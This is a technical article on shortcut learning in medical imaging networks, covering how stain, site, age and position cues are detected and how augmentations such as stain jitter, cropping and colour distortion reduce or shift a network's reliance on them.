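An augmentation can create a new cue if it is not independent of the label. Flipping is a standard augmentation, and Won and colleagues created the upside-down shortcut by flipping images in only one of the two categories.

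In real collections, some training images usually contradict the shortcut. *SpurBreast* shows that networks can use field strength, but the study by Bender and colleagues is more informative about how strong the link between cue and label has to be.

### Making the cue easier or harder to learn

Experiments with artificial links show what networks could do, but developers also need to know whether a link already in their data causes harm. Brown, Tomasev and colleagues (2023) developed a method for this in *Detecting shortcut learning for fair medical AI using shortcut testing* and applied it to age in chest X-rays. Age is a difficult case because it can be both a shortcut and a risk factor.

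Their network has a shared part that extracts features and two output heads, one for the disease and one for the patient's age. During training, the age head sends corrections back to the shared part, and the researchers multiply these by a chosen factor. A positive factor makes the features reveal age more clearly, zero leaves ordinary disease training, and a negative factor reverses the corrections so that the features reveal age less clearly. The researchers trained 125 networks, using 25 factors with five random starts each.

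They then froze each network and trained a new linear probe to predict age from it. The lower the probe's average error, the more strongly the network encodes age. A network trained only to predict age had an average error of 6.4 years, and always guessing the mean age gave an error of 13.6 years. The ordinary network for effusion (fluid around the lungs) was between the two, at 11.9 years.

Finally, the researchers checked whether networks that encoded age more strongly also had error rates that varied more with age. For effusion, the rank correlation was weak but statistically significant, at 0.22. The correlation rose to 0.67 when they removed some patients to create an 11-year age gap between ill and healthy people, and was not significant when they balanced the ages.

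Brown and colleagues also compared networks that encoded age about equally well, with errors of 8.5 to 9.5 years. Performance differed by an average of 1.6% per decade of age in networks trained on balanced data, and by 47% in networks trained on data with the age gap. Measuring only how well the networks encoded age would not have revealed this difference.

A model doesn't necessarily use a cue as a shortcut just because it encodes the cue, the cue is strongly linked to the diagnosis, and the model's errors vary with the cue. For example, one skin-disease model encoded age strongly, and its errors varied greatly with age. Patients with acne were also 18.6 years younger on average than the others. Yet changing how strongly the model encoded age made no significant difference to how much its errors varied with age. Brown and colleagues suggest other possible causes of this variation, such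 as acne looking different in older patients.

The method requires many training runs and a record of the attribute for each patient. It detects a shortcut but doesn't measure how much damage the shortcut does. It also works only if the factor changes the encoding over a wide range, so Brown and colleagues train a new probe for every network to check this.

### Four stains in kidney biopsies

Daouk, Becker and colleagues (2026), in *Shortcut Learning in Glomerular AI*, adapted this method to stain. They studied lupus nephritis, in which the immune system attacks the kidney's filtering units, called glomeruli. They used 9,674 patches from 365 slides at three centres, and 1,907 of the patches showed proliferative lesions, in which extra cells crowd the glomerulus. The patches were split fairly evenly between four stains: PAS, H&E, Jones and trichrome. These stains use different dyes, so they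 differ much more than two laboratories' versions of H&E.

Networks trained only to identify the stain did so almost perfectly. The researchers then trained networks with one head for lesions and one for stain, using the loss

L = μ₁ L_lesion + μ₂ L_stain.

A positive μ₂ rewards correct stain predictions and a negative μ₂ penalises them. If the networks used stain to detect lesions, lesion accuracy should rise as stain becomes easier to learn and fall as it becomes harder.

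No measure of lesion performance, including accuracy and AUROC, changed significantly at any setting. But strongly negative values of μ₂ made the lesion predictions unstable. Daouk and colleagues ran each network 50 times with parts randomly switched off, and the variance of its predictions rose from about 0.06 to about 0.5. They conclude that the networks did not use stain as a shortcut and that penalising correct stain predictions can do harm.

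The conclusion may well be right, but the experiment is weaker evidence for it than it seems. With a negative μ₂, the stain head scored much lower than the roughly 25% expected by chance, so it must have been using stain information to predict the wrong stain. The researchers describe this as learning an inverted label. The penalty therefore didn't remove stain information from the features, and the experiment had no condition in which that information was hard to use.

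Overall accuracy is also an insensitive measure of cue use. In the chest X-ray experiment with the 11-year age gap, reducing how strongly the model encoded age roughly halved the unfairness but lowered overall performance only slightly. Lesion accuracy for each stain would have been more informative, especially for any stain with an unusual lesion rate.

The paper doesn't give the lesion rate for each stain. If pathologists stained most biopsies in all four ways, the rates would be similar and stain couldn't help predict the lesion. Daouk and colleagues attribute the absence of a shortcut to the diversity of their data, but equally diverse data could still create one if lesion rates differed greatly between the four stains. They also split the data by slide, not by centre, so the study doesn't show how the networks perform at a new hospital.

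### Does a stain output at chance mean the stain information is gone?

Daouk and colleagues also propose a remedy that needs no stain labels. It trains the network to maximise the entropy of the stain head's output,

H = −Σ pₖ log pₖ,

where pₖ is the probability the head gives to stain k. Entropy is highest when all four probabilities are 0.25, so the head is maximally unsure. With this change, the stain head's accuracy stayed at chance and the lesion results remained stable. The researchers conclude that the method removes stain information.

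A stain-prediction head can reach maximum entropy while the features stay exactly as they were, so maximum entropy doesn't show that the stain information has been removed. If all the head's weights are zero, it gives each of the four stains a probability of 0.25 for any input. The entropy formula also doesn't include the actual stain, so training on it doesn't identify which information to remove.

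In the study's control, μ₂ was zero, so the stain head received no training, and its accuracy was also at chance. Nobody had tried to remove stain information from those networks, and stain is extremely easy to learn from these images. Chance accuracy therefore doesn't show whether the features lack stain information or the head never learned to detect it.

Adversarial training partly addresses this problem by training the head to predict the cue as well as it can while training the shared part to prevent this. The head can still miss information. In *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data* (2018), Elazar and Goldberg trained a text classifier to hide an attribute of the writer. The head trained alongside it predicted the attribute with 49.0% accuracy, about chance, but a new classifier with the same design and data reached 56.0%. *Age Predictors Through the Lens of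 Generalization, Bias Mitigation, and Interpretability* (2026) likewise recovered considerable information with a new probe after adversarial training.

*Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* (2022) proves, for a simplified network, that features that still contain the unwanted cue can give the adversarial head the same accuracy as clean features while performing better on the main task. Training can therefore select the features that contain the cue.

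To test the entropy method, researchers would freeze the trained network and train a new stain classifier on the features that the lesion head receives. They would do the same for a network trained without the entropy term and for one with random weights. If the new classifier still identified the stain almost perfectly, the method would have stopped the stain head from identifying the stain without removing stain information from the features. If its accuracy dropped to about 25%, the claim that the method removes this information would be much stronger, although a more flexible classifier might still recover some of it.

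It may not be necessary to remove the cue from the model completely. In the retinal scans, adversarial training raised the AUROC on the reversed data from 0.74 to 0.93, although a probe could still detect the filter 76% of the time. The important question for diagnosis is whether the lesion head still responds to the cue, and testing on data with the link between cue and label reversed measures this more directly than a probe does.

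### Subgroup tests also find biological shortcuts

Researchers can hold a suspected cue constant by testing within subgroups, for example by comparing patients only with others from the same hospital. This also works for cues in the tissue itself, which changing the stain or scanner would not reveal.

The University of Warwick's *AI cancer tools risk “shortcut learning” rather than detecting true biology* (March 2026) describes such an analysis by Muhammad Dawood, Fayyaz Minhas and colleagues. They used more than 8,000 patient samples from breast, bowel, lung and endometrial cancer to examine models that predict molecular features of tumours from slides. For example, the BRAF mutation often occurs with microsatellite instability, so a model can learn to recognise the instability and predict the mutation from it.

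Suppose 150 of 1,000 tumours have the instability, and 75 of these and 50 of the other 850 have a BRAF mutation. A model that detects only the instability would have an AUROC of 0.76 for the mutation. Within either group, it would give every tumour the same score, so its AUROC would be 0.5.

The Warwick researchers found that the models' accuracy fell substantially within subgroups such as high-grade breast cancers or tumours with microsatellite instability. They also compared the models with predictions based only on tumour grade, which pathologists already record. For some tasks, the models were just over 80% accurate, while grade alone gave about 75%.

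Preserved-site cross-validation would probably not reveal this problem, because the mutation and the instability tend to occur together at new hospitals too. BRAF mutation in bowel cancer was among the features that models could still predict when Howard and colleagues kept the training and test hospitals separate. A model that relies on the instability could perform well on average at a new hospital but be wrong for patients who have only one of the two. Colour augmentation wouldn't help either, because the cue is a real feature of the tissue.

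Accuracy can fall within a subgroup even when a model doesn't use a shortcut, because patients in the same subgroup are more alike and may be harder to tell apart. Smaller groups also make the results less certain. Subgroup tests only work for cues that researchers have thought of and recorded. Records usually include tumour grade, but rarely the age of a staining solution or the wear on a blade.

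## In theory, when does an augmentation remove a shortcut?

An augmentation removes a shortcut if it makes the cue useless for predicting the label in the training images and preserves the features needed for diagnosis. Suppose a developer recolours every patch from hospitals A and B, choosing A's purple or B's pink at random. Purple patches are then no more likely to be cancerous than pink ones, so colour doesn't help the network predict the label, and the nuclei keep their shapes.

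The developer has to apply the recolouring to every image. If the developer recolours only half the patches at random, 650 of the 1,000 tumour patches are purple but only 350 of the healthy ones, so the odds that a purple patch is tumour are still almost 2 to 1. Converting half the patches to grayscale, with no other colour change, works even worse. The network can distinguish the patches that are still in colour, and among those the odds remain 4 to 1.

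*Consistency Regularization for Domain Generalization with Logit Attribution Matching* (2023) puts the ideal case into a theorem. It separates the causal factors behind an image, which determine the label, from non-causal ones such as the stain, and assumes that causal factors relate to the label in the same way everywhere. A model that predicts as well as possible on its training source will then also do so on a new source if two conditions hold:

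- The model gives the same prediction for any two images that differ only in non-causal factors.
- All the causal factors found in the new source also occur in the training source.

Augmentation works towards the first condition, which the paper calls difficult to verify or fully attain. It can't help with the second, because recolouring doesn't prepare a network for a tumour type missing from its training slides.

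Someone also has to decide which features are causal, because the training data can't settle this. Alavi (2026) proves this in *Peel, Don't Whack* for two features that both predict the label. On images where the two disagree, a classifier that is 90% accurate if one feature determines the diagnosis is only 10% accurate if the other does. The weight penalties that Hong and colleagues studied have this problem because they can't distinguish a shortcut from a genuine cause that varies with it. Stain jitter has an advantage because it uses the outside knowledge that a darker dye doesn't make tissue cancerous.

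### Four kinds of feature, three kinds of augmentation

Some differences between hospitals are worth keeping. Gao, Sagawa and colleagues (2023), in *Out-of-Domain Robustness via Targeted Augmentations*, therefore sort features by two questions:

| Feature | Varies between hospitals? | Predicts the label at new hospitals? | Example in tissue |
|---|---|---|---|
| x_obj | no | yes | tumour traits common everywhere |
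| x_noise | no | no | orientation of the tissue |
| x_d:robust | yes | yes | signs of cancer stage |
| x_d:spu | yes | no | stain colour |

Cancer stage varies because hospitals treat different patients, but its visible signs help identify tumours anywhere.

Generic augmentations, such as flips, randomise only x_noise. Domain-invariant augmentations randomise everything that varies between hospitals, including x_d:robust. Targeted augmentations randomise x_d:spu and leave the rest unchanged.

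For tissue, the targeted augmentation is stain jitter. It converts each pixel x to estimated dye amounts S = −log(x + ε) M⁻¹, where M is a fixed table of dye colours and ε a tiny constant. It then multiplies S by a random factor α, adds a random shift β and converts back:

x′ = exp[−(αS + β) M] − ε.

With a strength of 0.2, for example, α lies between 0.8 and 1.2 and β between −0.2 and 0.2. The nuclei keep their positions, and any blur and compression blocks remain in the image.

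Gao and colleagues tested whether it helps to keep robust features, using photographs from automatic wildlife cameras. Their augmentation cuts out the animal and pastes it onto another background. Using any camera's background raised the F1 score at new cameras from 30.2% to 34.7%. Using only backgrounds from cameras that had recorded the same species raised it to 36.5%, apparently because this roughly preserves the habitat. The pattern was the same for recordings of bird calls, where the score was 27.8% without augmentation, 33.7% with backgrounds from any region and 37.8% with backgrounds from the same region.

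### What the theorems prove

The proofs use a simplified setting in which the model is linear and predicts a number instead of a category. Each hospital has hidden attributes μ, some robust and some spurious, drawn independently from a normal distribution with variance τ². The matching features in its images vary around those attributes with variance σ². The number to predict is

y = β_obj · x_obj + β_robust · μ_robust + noise,

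so the spurious attributes have no effect on it.

Excess error is the average squared error at new hospitals minus that of the best possible linear model. Let D be the number of training hospitals and p the number of attributes, of which p_robust are robust. With unlimited images from each hospital, the expected excess error is:

| Augmentation | Excess error | Theorem |
|---|---|---|
| None or generic | at least C(1 − D/p), if D < p | 1 |
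| Targeted | shrinks roughly as log D / D, once D is large enough relative to p_robust | 2 |
| Domain-invariant | exactly C, for any D | 4 |

Here C = τ²γ²‖β_robust‖² / (1 + γ²), with γ² = τ²/σ². It is the price of ignoring every feature that varies between hospitals.

Theorem 3 combines the first two results. If γ² > 1 and p_robust is small enough relative to p, targeted augmentation gives a lower expected error than no augmentation whenever

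4γ⁴/(γ² − 1)² × (p_robust + 2) ln(2p) < D < p − 4(p_robust + 2) ln(2p).

Gao and colleagues ran simulations with 5 robust attributes, 500 spurious ones and γ² = 10. For those values, the theorem guarantees an improvement only with 240 to 311 training hospitals. Camelyon17, the tissue collection on which they also tested stain jitter, has three training hospitals. Targeted augmentation helped well outside the guaranteed range in the simulations, so the guarantee is conservative, but the theorem alone can't justify stain jitter for a typical medical collection.

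With three hospitals and the simulation's values, Theorem 1 implies an excess error of at least 99.4% of C without augmentation. By the same reasoning, at least 1 − 3/5 = 40% of C remains with targeted augmentation, because three hospitals can't determine five robust attributes. Randomising the stain could therefore help a lot, but it wouldn't make up for having so few hospitals.

### Why more images from the same hospitals don't help

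Theorem 1 assumes unlimited images from each hospital, and the error still remains. Stain darkness may be unrelated to cancer stage across all hospitals, but among three hospitals, the one with the darkest stain may happen to treat the most advanced cancers. The chance correlation between two unrelated hospital properties has a typical size of 1/√(D − 1), where D is the number of hospitals. This is 0.71 for three hospitals and 0.14 for 50. With more slides from the same three hospitals, we could measure both properties more precisely, but the correlation between them would stay the same.

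Generic augmentation fails for the same reason, since flipping a slide is much like collecting another one from the same hospital. But it helps when images are scarce. In simulations with 5,000 images in total instead of 100,000, it reduced the error by making individual images harder to memorise. With fewer than 1,000 hospitals, it still did clearly worse than targeted augmentation.

Domain-invariant augmentation also did better than no augmentation in the small simulations when there were few hospitals. This may explain why pasting animals onto any background helped with the wildlife photographs, although such augmentations have a high error under Theorem 4.

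### Which assumptions real images break

In the linear setting, the stain is a separate set of numbers that an augmentation can replace without changing anything else, but in a real patch every pixel's colour depends on both the dye and the tissue. The theory also assumes that spurious features are independent of the label across all hospitals, while average colour is related to the label because crowded tumour nuclei make a patch more purple. In Camelyon17's training hospitals, tumour and healthy patches differ in average colour, and Gao and colleagues point out that a model can classify patches with a simple colour threshold. They treat average colour as a spurious cue, but part of the difference could be biological.

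The theory also assumes that the training hospitals are a random sample of the hospitals where people will use the model. Hospitals that share slides for research may differ from the rest in their equipment and patients.

Colour jitter adds a random change to a slide's existing colour. This breaks the assumption that matters most for jitter, which is that augmentation replaces the spurious feature with a new value drawn from the full range across hospitals. A dark slide made randomly lighter or darker is still, on average, darker than a pale slide treated the same way.

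### How much jitter is enough?

Suppose a stain value follows a normal distribution at each of two hospitals, with means 2 units apart and a standard deviation of s = 0.5 within each. Jitter adds a random number with mean 0 and standard deviation j. The AUROC for telling the hospitals apart by stain is then

AUROC = Φ(2 / √(2(s² + j²))),

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. Without jitter, this is Φ(2.83) = 0.998. With j = 1 it is Φ(1.26), or about 0.90, and with j = 2 it is Φ(0.69), or about 0.75. Reaching 0.55 would take a j of about 11, more than five times the difference between the hospitals. It never reaches 0.5.

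These figures describe the jittered training images. Test images normally have no jitter, so ranking them by stain still separates the two hospitals with an AUROC of 0.998. Jitter helps only by training the network to give the stain less weight.

The same example shows how much less. The best estimate of the log odds that a patch came from the darker hospital is 2(x − m)/(s² + j²), where x is the stain value and m the midpoint between the hospitals. Suppose the darker hospital is A, with tumours in 80% of its images, and the other is B, with 20%. A classifier that has learned only from jittered stain values then sees a clean patch with A's average shade:

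| Jitter (j) | AUROC for hospital, training images | Log odds of hospital A, clean patch | Predicted tumour probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.998 | 8 | 80% |
| 1 | 0.90 | 1.6 | 70% |
| 2 | 0.75 | 0.47 | 57% |

At j = 2, the stain moves the prediction only from 50% to 57%. Clear evidence in the tissue can easily outweigh that shift, but if the evidence is weak, the stain can still determine which patient ranks higher.

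Three practical details change the result:

- **Limited range:** Most software draws jitter from a fixed range instead of a normal distribution. If the range is only half a unit either way, the two hospitals' shades hardly overlap and the shortcut survives almost intact.
- **Whole slides:** Some models learn from many patches of a slide together. If software draws new jitter for each patch, the changes average out. With 100 patches, j = 2 and a spread of 0.5 between slides, the AUROC for the hospital is back at about 0.996. Using the same random change for the whole slide avoids this.
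- **Damage to the tissue:** Pixel values run only from 0 to 255, so very strong jitter pushes many of them to the limits and erases the contrast between nuclei and their surroundings. The augmentation then no longer keeps the features that carry the diagnosis.

### Randomising one cue can expose another

Colour is only one part of a site signature, and removing one cue can leave a network relying on the others, as Li, Evtimov and colleagues (2023) showed in *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma*. Each image in their UrbanCars dataset shows a car in front of a background, with another object beside it. The network has to tell city cars, such as sedans, from country cars, such as trucks. The background and the object each match the type of car in 95% of training images, independently of each other, so neither matches in only 0.25%.

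The researchers trained ResNet-50 in several ways. They measured how far accuracy on images with misleading cues differed, in percentage points, from accuracy on images with the training set's usual mix:

| Training method | Background misleads | Object misleads | Both mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | −15.3 | −11.2 | −69.2 |
| CutMix | −45.0 | −4.8 | −86.5 |
| AugMix | −10.3 | −12.1 | −70.2 |
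| CF+F | −16.0 | +0.4 | −19.4 |
| Group DRO, background labels only | −4.2 | −26.9 | −56.5 |
| Last Layer Ensemble | −2.1 | −2.7 | −5.9 |

CutMix, which pastes part of one image into another, reduced the network's dependence on the object but nearly tripled the drop on misleading backgrounds. Group DRO, which gives extra weight to the group of images the network handles worst, more than doubled the drop on misleading objects when the researchers grouped images only by background. The evidence is much weaker against AugMix, which mixes randomly altered copies of an image, and CF+F, an augmentation aimed at shortcuts. With these two, any drop that grew did so by at most one point, and each figure for a single misleading cue comes from about 250 test images.

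Li and colleagues found a natural example in ImageNet, a large collection of everyday photographs. Many training images of cartons have a Chinese watermark, and adding a similar watermark to every test image lowered ResNet-50's accuracy from 76.1% to 49.4%. In a separate test that retrained only the last layer, the watermark raised accuracy on cartons by 30 points. Augmentations that randomised texture or background increased this gain to 36 points. ImageNet has only 50 test images per category, so the 6-point difference is three images.

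Their own method, Last Layer Ensemble, trains a separate final layer for each augmentation and another classifier that sets the weight given to each layer's output. It greatly reduced all three drops in UrbanCars, but it needs a suitable augmentation for every cue, so developers have to know what the cues are.

### When accuracy falls because a helpful cue is gone

Accuracy can fall on some images even if the network doesn't rely any more heavily on the remaining cue. Alavi shows this in a simplified model where the cues are independent once the label is known. A cue that matches the label with probability ρ has the strength

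s = ln(ρ / (1 − ρ)),

and the diagnostic feature has a strength calculated in the same way. Each cue adds its strength if it points to the right label and subtracts it if it misleads, and the prediction is correct if the total is above zero. Randomising a cue sets its strength to zero and leaves the others unchanged.

Suppose tissue structure indicates the correct label 80% of the time (strength 1.39), stain 95% (2.94) and blur 88% (1.99). On an image where only blur misleads, the total is 1.39 + 2.94 − 1.99 = 2.34, so the prediction is correct. Stain jitter that fully randomises the stain reduces the total to 1.39 − 1.99 = −0.60, and the prediction becomes wrong because the stain no longer compensates for the blur. On an image where both cues mislead, the same jitter raises the total from −3.54 to −0.60, but the prediction is still wrong. Randomising the blur too brings both totals to 1.39.

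In this model, randomising more cues never lowers accuracy on the worst combination of misleading cues, though it can lower accuracy on other combinations. Randomising every cue is unnecessary if the diagnostic feature is stronger than all the unrandomised cues combined.

Alavi tested these predictions on photographs of cats and dogs with four planted cues: a corner patch, a colour tint, a border and a faint pattern of stripes. Each cue matched the label 95% of the time. An ordinary ResNet-18 was 99.2% accurate on images with the usual cues and 0% accurate on the worst combination of cues. Randomising all four cues raised accuracy on the worst combination to 70.9%, close to the roughly 73% achievable from the animals alone. When Alavi randomised a helpful cue while another cue was still misleading, accuracy fell by an average of 32.7 points.

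One prediction was that randomising another cue wouldn't change accuracy on images whose misleading cues had all been randomised already, but accuracy fell by 8.5 points. The network had been using the cues to correctly classify images in which it couldn't recognise the animal.

Randomising some cues also didn't protect against others. With eight planted cues, randomising four lowered accuracy by 42.4 points on images where only some of the other four were misleading. Colour jitter therefore probably wouldn't make a network ignore blur or compression.

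In a rerun of UrbanCars, randomising both the background and the object on every training image raised worst-group accuracy from 20.0% to 94.1%. This worked because the images were assembled from separate layers, so software could replace either cue exactly. Editing is less reliable without such layers. When AI tools chose and made the edits, worst-group accuracy reached only 72.0%. In the bird and car collections where Alavi could check the result, only 14% to 43% of accepted edits meant to change the background did so.

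### Edits that change the diagnosis

An augmentation can also damage the diagnostic feature while keeping the old label. If one cue remains that matches the label with probability ρ, and the diagnostic feature is right with probability p, Alavi's model tolerates such errors only while their share of the training images stays below

δ* = (p − ρ) / (2p − 1).

With p = 0.8 and ρ = 0.7, the limit is about 17%. If no cue remains, ρ is effectively 0.5 and the limit rises to 50%.

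The limits were lower in a test on bird photographs with two cues, background and watermark, partly because one category was much rarer than the other. When only the background was randomised, pasting in the wrong kind of bird in 5% of images lowered accuracy in the worst group from 93.4% to 63.4%. Colour jitter is rarely as drastic as swapping the object, but the result suggests that strong jitter calls for more care when other parts of the site signature remain.

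### Cues that come from the same hospital

In both UrbanCars and Alavi's model, the cues are independent once the label is known, but the cues in a site signature remain correlated because stain, blur and compression all come from the same hospital. If hospital A's slides are purple and sharp and hospital B's are pink and blurred, either cue is enough to identify the hospital. A network that can no longer use the stain can still use sharpness and be right for 80% of the images, as before.

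A network that relied on both stain and sharpness may then shift to relying on sharpness alone, because jitter makes the stain unreliable. At a new hospital with sharp slides and pink stain, this network would tend to predict "tumour", whereas without jitter the two cues would have partly cancelled out.

Grommelt and colleagues' results with detectors of AI-generated images fit this account, since most of the gain came only after they matched image size as well as compression. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024), a survey, warns that removing known shortcuts can lead models to exploit unknown ones. *MiMu* (2025), which proposes a method for reducing several shortcuts at once, calls the effect of their interaction unknown and suggests that a weak shortcut may sometimes reduce reliance on a strong one.

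Few medical imaging studies have tested several cues at once. *Preventing Shortcut Learning in Medical Image Analysis through Intermediate Layer Knowledge Distillation* (2025) planted two cues in skin images and chest X-rays. Its method, which trains a network to imitate a specialist network, outperformed the alternatives however common the cues were. But one cue indicated disease and the other its absence, so the experiment doesn't show what happens when a hospital's stain, blur and compression all indicate the same diagnosis.

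## What does random cropping do, and why is it paired with colour changes?

Random cropping makes an object's position in the frame a less reliable cue, but it can also make a network rely more on texture. When a network learns without human labels, cropping alone leaves colour as an even easier cue, because two crops of one image usually have the same colours. Developers add colour changes mainly to remove that cue.

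### Position in the frame

The network that Lin and colleagues trained to outline skin lesions missed lesions near the edge of the image because of how it handled borders. Such a network computes its output for each pixel from the surrounding pixels. At the border some of these are missing, so the software fills the gap with zeros. A band of zeros appears nowhere else, so it is a sign that a pixel is near the edge. Because the training lesions were nearly always in the middle, the network could learn to label pixels near the zeros as healthy skin.

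Lin and colleagues cut each photograph into quarters and kept one at random, which moved many lesions to the edge. A network trained on whole photographs became less accurate with distance from the centre, while one trained on the quarters was about equally accurate everywhere. Scaling the quarters up to the standard input size also made the lesions look twice as large, which may have lowered the first network's accuracy, but the unfamiliar size alone wouldn't explain why it did worse towards the edges. They also report that fewer than 15% of papers on outlining skin lesions since 2014 had used random cropping.

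Mild cropping leaves much of the position cue in place. A crop with 64% of a photograph's area is 80% as wide, so a lesion in the exact middle of the photograph can end up off-centre by at most an eighth of the crop's width. A crop with a quarter of the area can put the lesion in a corner.

Position is less of a problem in tissue images, because software usually cuts patches from a grid without regard to their content. Position can become a cue when developers cut patches around annotated cells. Zimmermann, Tenenholtz and colleagues (2024), in *Adapting Self-Supervised Learning for Computational Pathology*, built a test from 21,806 annotations of dividing cells and lookalikes, and shifted each patch at random so that the cell was not in the centre.

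Cropping can also remove the evidence for the label. Each annotation in that test is a 50-pixel square in a 224-pixel patch. Even if the cell were in the centre, PyTorch's default crops would cut into the square or miss it about one time in five, and the label would still be "dividing". Square crops covering at least 38% of the patch's area would always contain a centred annotation.

### Why cropping favours texture

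*The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks* (Hermann, Chen and Kornblith, 2019) tested whether cropping changes which features a network uses. The test used 1,200 images in which software had given one object the texture of another, such as a knife with elephant skin. A network can classify such an image by its shape ("knife"), by its texture ("elephant") or as something else.

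Shape bias is the share of shape answers among the answers that match either the shape or the texture:

shape bias = shape matches / (shape matches + texture matches).

A ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet with random crops classified 11.7% of the images by shape and 48.4% by texture, so its shape bias was 11.7 / 60.1 = 19.5%. The measure excludes the other 40%, where the network's prediction matched neither.

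When the researchers always used the centre of the training photographs instead of random crops, shape bias rose in all four networks they tested, and accuracy on ordinary photographs fell:

| Network | Shape bias, random crops | Shape bias, centre crops | Accuracy, random crops | Accuracy, centre crops |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 28.2% | 37.5% | 56.4% | 50.7% |
| VGG16 | 11.2% | 15.8% | 71.8% | 62.5% |
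| ResNet-50 | 19.5% | 28.4% | 76.6% | 70.7% |
| Inception-ResNet v2 | 23.1% | 27.9% | 80.3% | 77.3% |

The researchers suggest that random cropping favours texture because a crop often cuts off part of a large object. One crop of an elephant may show an ear and another a leg, but nearly every crop shows its skin, so texture becomes the more reliable cue. Two other results support this explanation. Shape bias rose as the researchers raised the minimum crop size. Networks trained on centre crops also had a higher shape bias than those trained on random crops throughout training, so overfitting late in training is unlikely to be the whole reason for the difference.

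Hermann and colleagues then kept the random crops and added other augmentations to ResNet-50's training one at a time. They also tested the networks on hand-drawn sketches of the same categories, which have outlines but little texture:

| Training, each row adding to the last | Shape bias | Accuracy, photographs | Accuracy, sketches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random crops only | 19.5% | 76.6% | 22.4% |
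| Colour distortion | 25.8% | 76.9% | 28.1% |
| Blur | 30.7% | 76.8% | 29.0% |
| Noise | 36.1% | 75.9% | 29.8% |
| Crops of at least 64% of the area | 48.7% | 73.5% | 30.9% |
| Augmenting 75% of images, not 50% | 55.2% | 72.0% | 30.4% |
| Training three times as long | 62.2% | 71.1% | 30.5% |

Colour distortion produced most of the improvement on sketches without lowering accuracy on photographs. Larger crops increased shape bias the most, but they lowered accuracy on photographs by 2.4 points and raised it on sketches by only 1.1. The last two steps raised shape bias further without helping on sketches, so a higher shape bias isn't always an improvement. Large crops also preserve the position cue, so a developer can't discourage reliance on both position and texture through crop size alone.

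### Texture may be the right cue in tissue

A preference for texture is a fault in a network that has to recognise objects such as knives, but not necessarily in one that classifies tissue, because a tissue patch rarely contains a single object that can be identified by its outline. *Virchow2* (Zimmermann, Vorontsov and colleagues, 2024) describes tissue patterns as repetitive and without a fixed orientation. Fat, mucus and dense tumour have different patterns that continue across the patch, so a crop usually still shows which one it is. The shape of a single nucleus also matters for diagnosis, but it is a fine detail of the patch, and the test with repainted objects doesn't measure how well a network uses it.

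But Howard and colleagues found that hospitals leave traces in texture as well. If cropping makes a network rely more on texture, the network could therefore become better at recognising tissue, more dependent on the site signature, or both. The experiments on photographs can't show which, because the textures in them came from the objects, not the cameras. To test this on tissue, researchers could train networks with different crop sizes and compare how much accuracy each one loses at new hospitals.

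### A puzzle solved with the lens

The strongest evidence that cropping needs colour changes comes from self-supervised learning, which trains a network on a task whose answers software can generate from the images, so nobody has to label them. Researchers then reuse the network's features for other tasks, as they do with most pathology foundation models. If the network solves the training task with a low-level cue, its features may be of little use for those other tasks.

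Doersch, Gupta and Efros (2015), in *Unsupervised Visual Representation Learning by Context Prediction*, had a network predict which of eight positions one patch of a photograph occupied relative to another. They expected this to require recognising objects, since someone who recognises a cat's ear and its nose knows which is higher. They left a gap of half a patch between the patches and shifted each by up to 7 pixels, to keep the network from relying on lines that continue from one patch into the other.

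The network also used colour fringes created by the camera lens. A lens bends different colours by different amounts, and in some cameras this makes the green part of the image slightly smaller than the red and blue parts. The result is faint green and magenta fringes that depend on where a patch lies relative to the middle of the photograph. A network that detects these fringes can locate each patch separately and work out their relative position from the two locations.

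The researchers confirmed this by training a network to predict a patch's location. On the 10% of images where it did best, the average error was 0.255, compared with 0.371 for always guessing the centre. They then removed the difference between green and magenta from every pixel x = (R, G, B):

x′ = x − (a·x / 6) a, with a = (−1, 2, −1).

This raised the error to 0.321, removing a little over half of the network's advantage over guessing. Part of the remaining advantage may only reflect the choice of the best 10% of images. Randomly replacing two of the three colour channels with noise produced features that were about as useful later.

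Such a fix would remove useful colour information from stained tissue. For the purple nucleus with values (100, 60, 140), a·x is −120, so the pixel becomes (80, 100, 120), a bluish gray. The pink surroundings, (230, 150, 190), also give −120 and become (210, 190, 170), a pale beige. The formula removes the magenta tint of both dyes, but the nucleus stays darker and bluer than its surroundings.

Van Hoorick and Vondrick (2020), in *Dissecting Image Crops*, measured the position traces without selecting the best images. They trained a network on small patches from about 700,000 photographs to predict which of 16 grid cells each patch came from. It was right about 21% of the time, compared with 6% for guessing. Its accuracy rose when they exaggerated either the green fringes or the darkening towards the corners in the test photographs. A crop can therefore carry traces of its original position,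 even though its contents have moved within the frame.

*Automatic Shortcut Removal for Self-Supervised Representation Learning* (Minderer, Bachem and colleagues, 2020) shows how much damage a fringe can do by adding an artificial one to CIFAR-10 photographs. A network had to predict how far each photograph had been rotated, and the fringe revealed the answer. A classifier trained on the network's features then recognised 19.3% of the objects, compared with 81.8% without the fringe. Accuracy recovered to 73.5% when a second network altered the images slightly to make the rotation task harder.

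Minderer and colleagues list other cues that have spoiled self-supervised tasks, including traces of resizing and compression. They also warn that nobody can know in advance whether removing a cue is safe, because a later task may depend on it.

### Two crops with the same colours

The SimCLR method uses a different training task, called contrastive learning. It makes two randomly altered views of every image in a batch, and the network has to match each view with its partner among all the others. For views i and j of the same image, the loss is

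ℓ(i,j) = −log [ exp(sim(zᵢ, zⱼ)/τ) / Σ exp(sim(zᵢ, zₖ)/τ) ],

where z is the network's output for a view, sim is a similarity between −1 and 1, and the sum runs over every view k except i itself. The constant τ controls how sharply the loss separates similar from dissimilar views. With τ = 0.1, a similarity of 0.9 to the partner counts e⁴, or about 55, times as much as a similarity of 0.5 to another view. The loss is low whenever the partner stands out clearly, whatever feature makes it stand out.

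If the views differ only in cropping, colour can be that feature. A colour histogram counts how many pixels have each intensity and ignores where they are. *A Simple Framework for Contrastive Learning of Visual Representations* shows that different crops of one photograph have similar histograms, and that these alone are enough to tell photographs apart. The paper offers this as a conjecture for why cropping needs colour distortion. On ImageNet, a simple classifier trained on the features was right this often:

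| Change between the two views | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Cropping alone | 33.1% |
| Colour distortion alone | 18.8% |
| Cropping and colour distortion | 56.3% |

This experiment altered only one of the two views, which lowers all the scores. The usual recipe, which alters both views and adds blur, reached 64.5% after 100 passes through the data.

The colour changes help because software draws them separately for each view. If both views received the same change, their histograms would still match.

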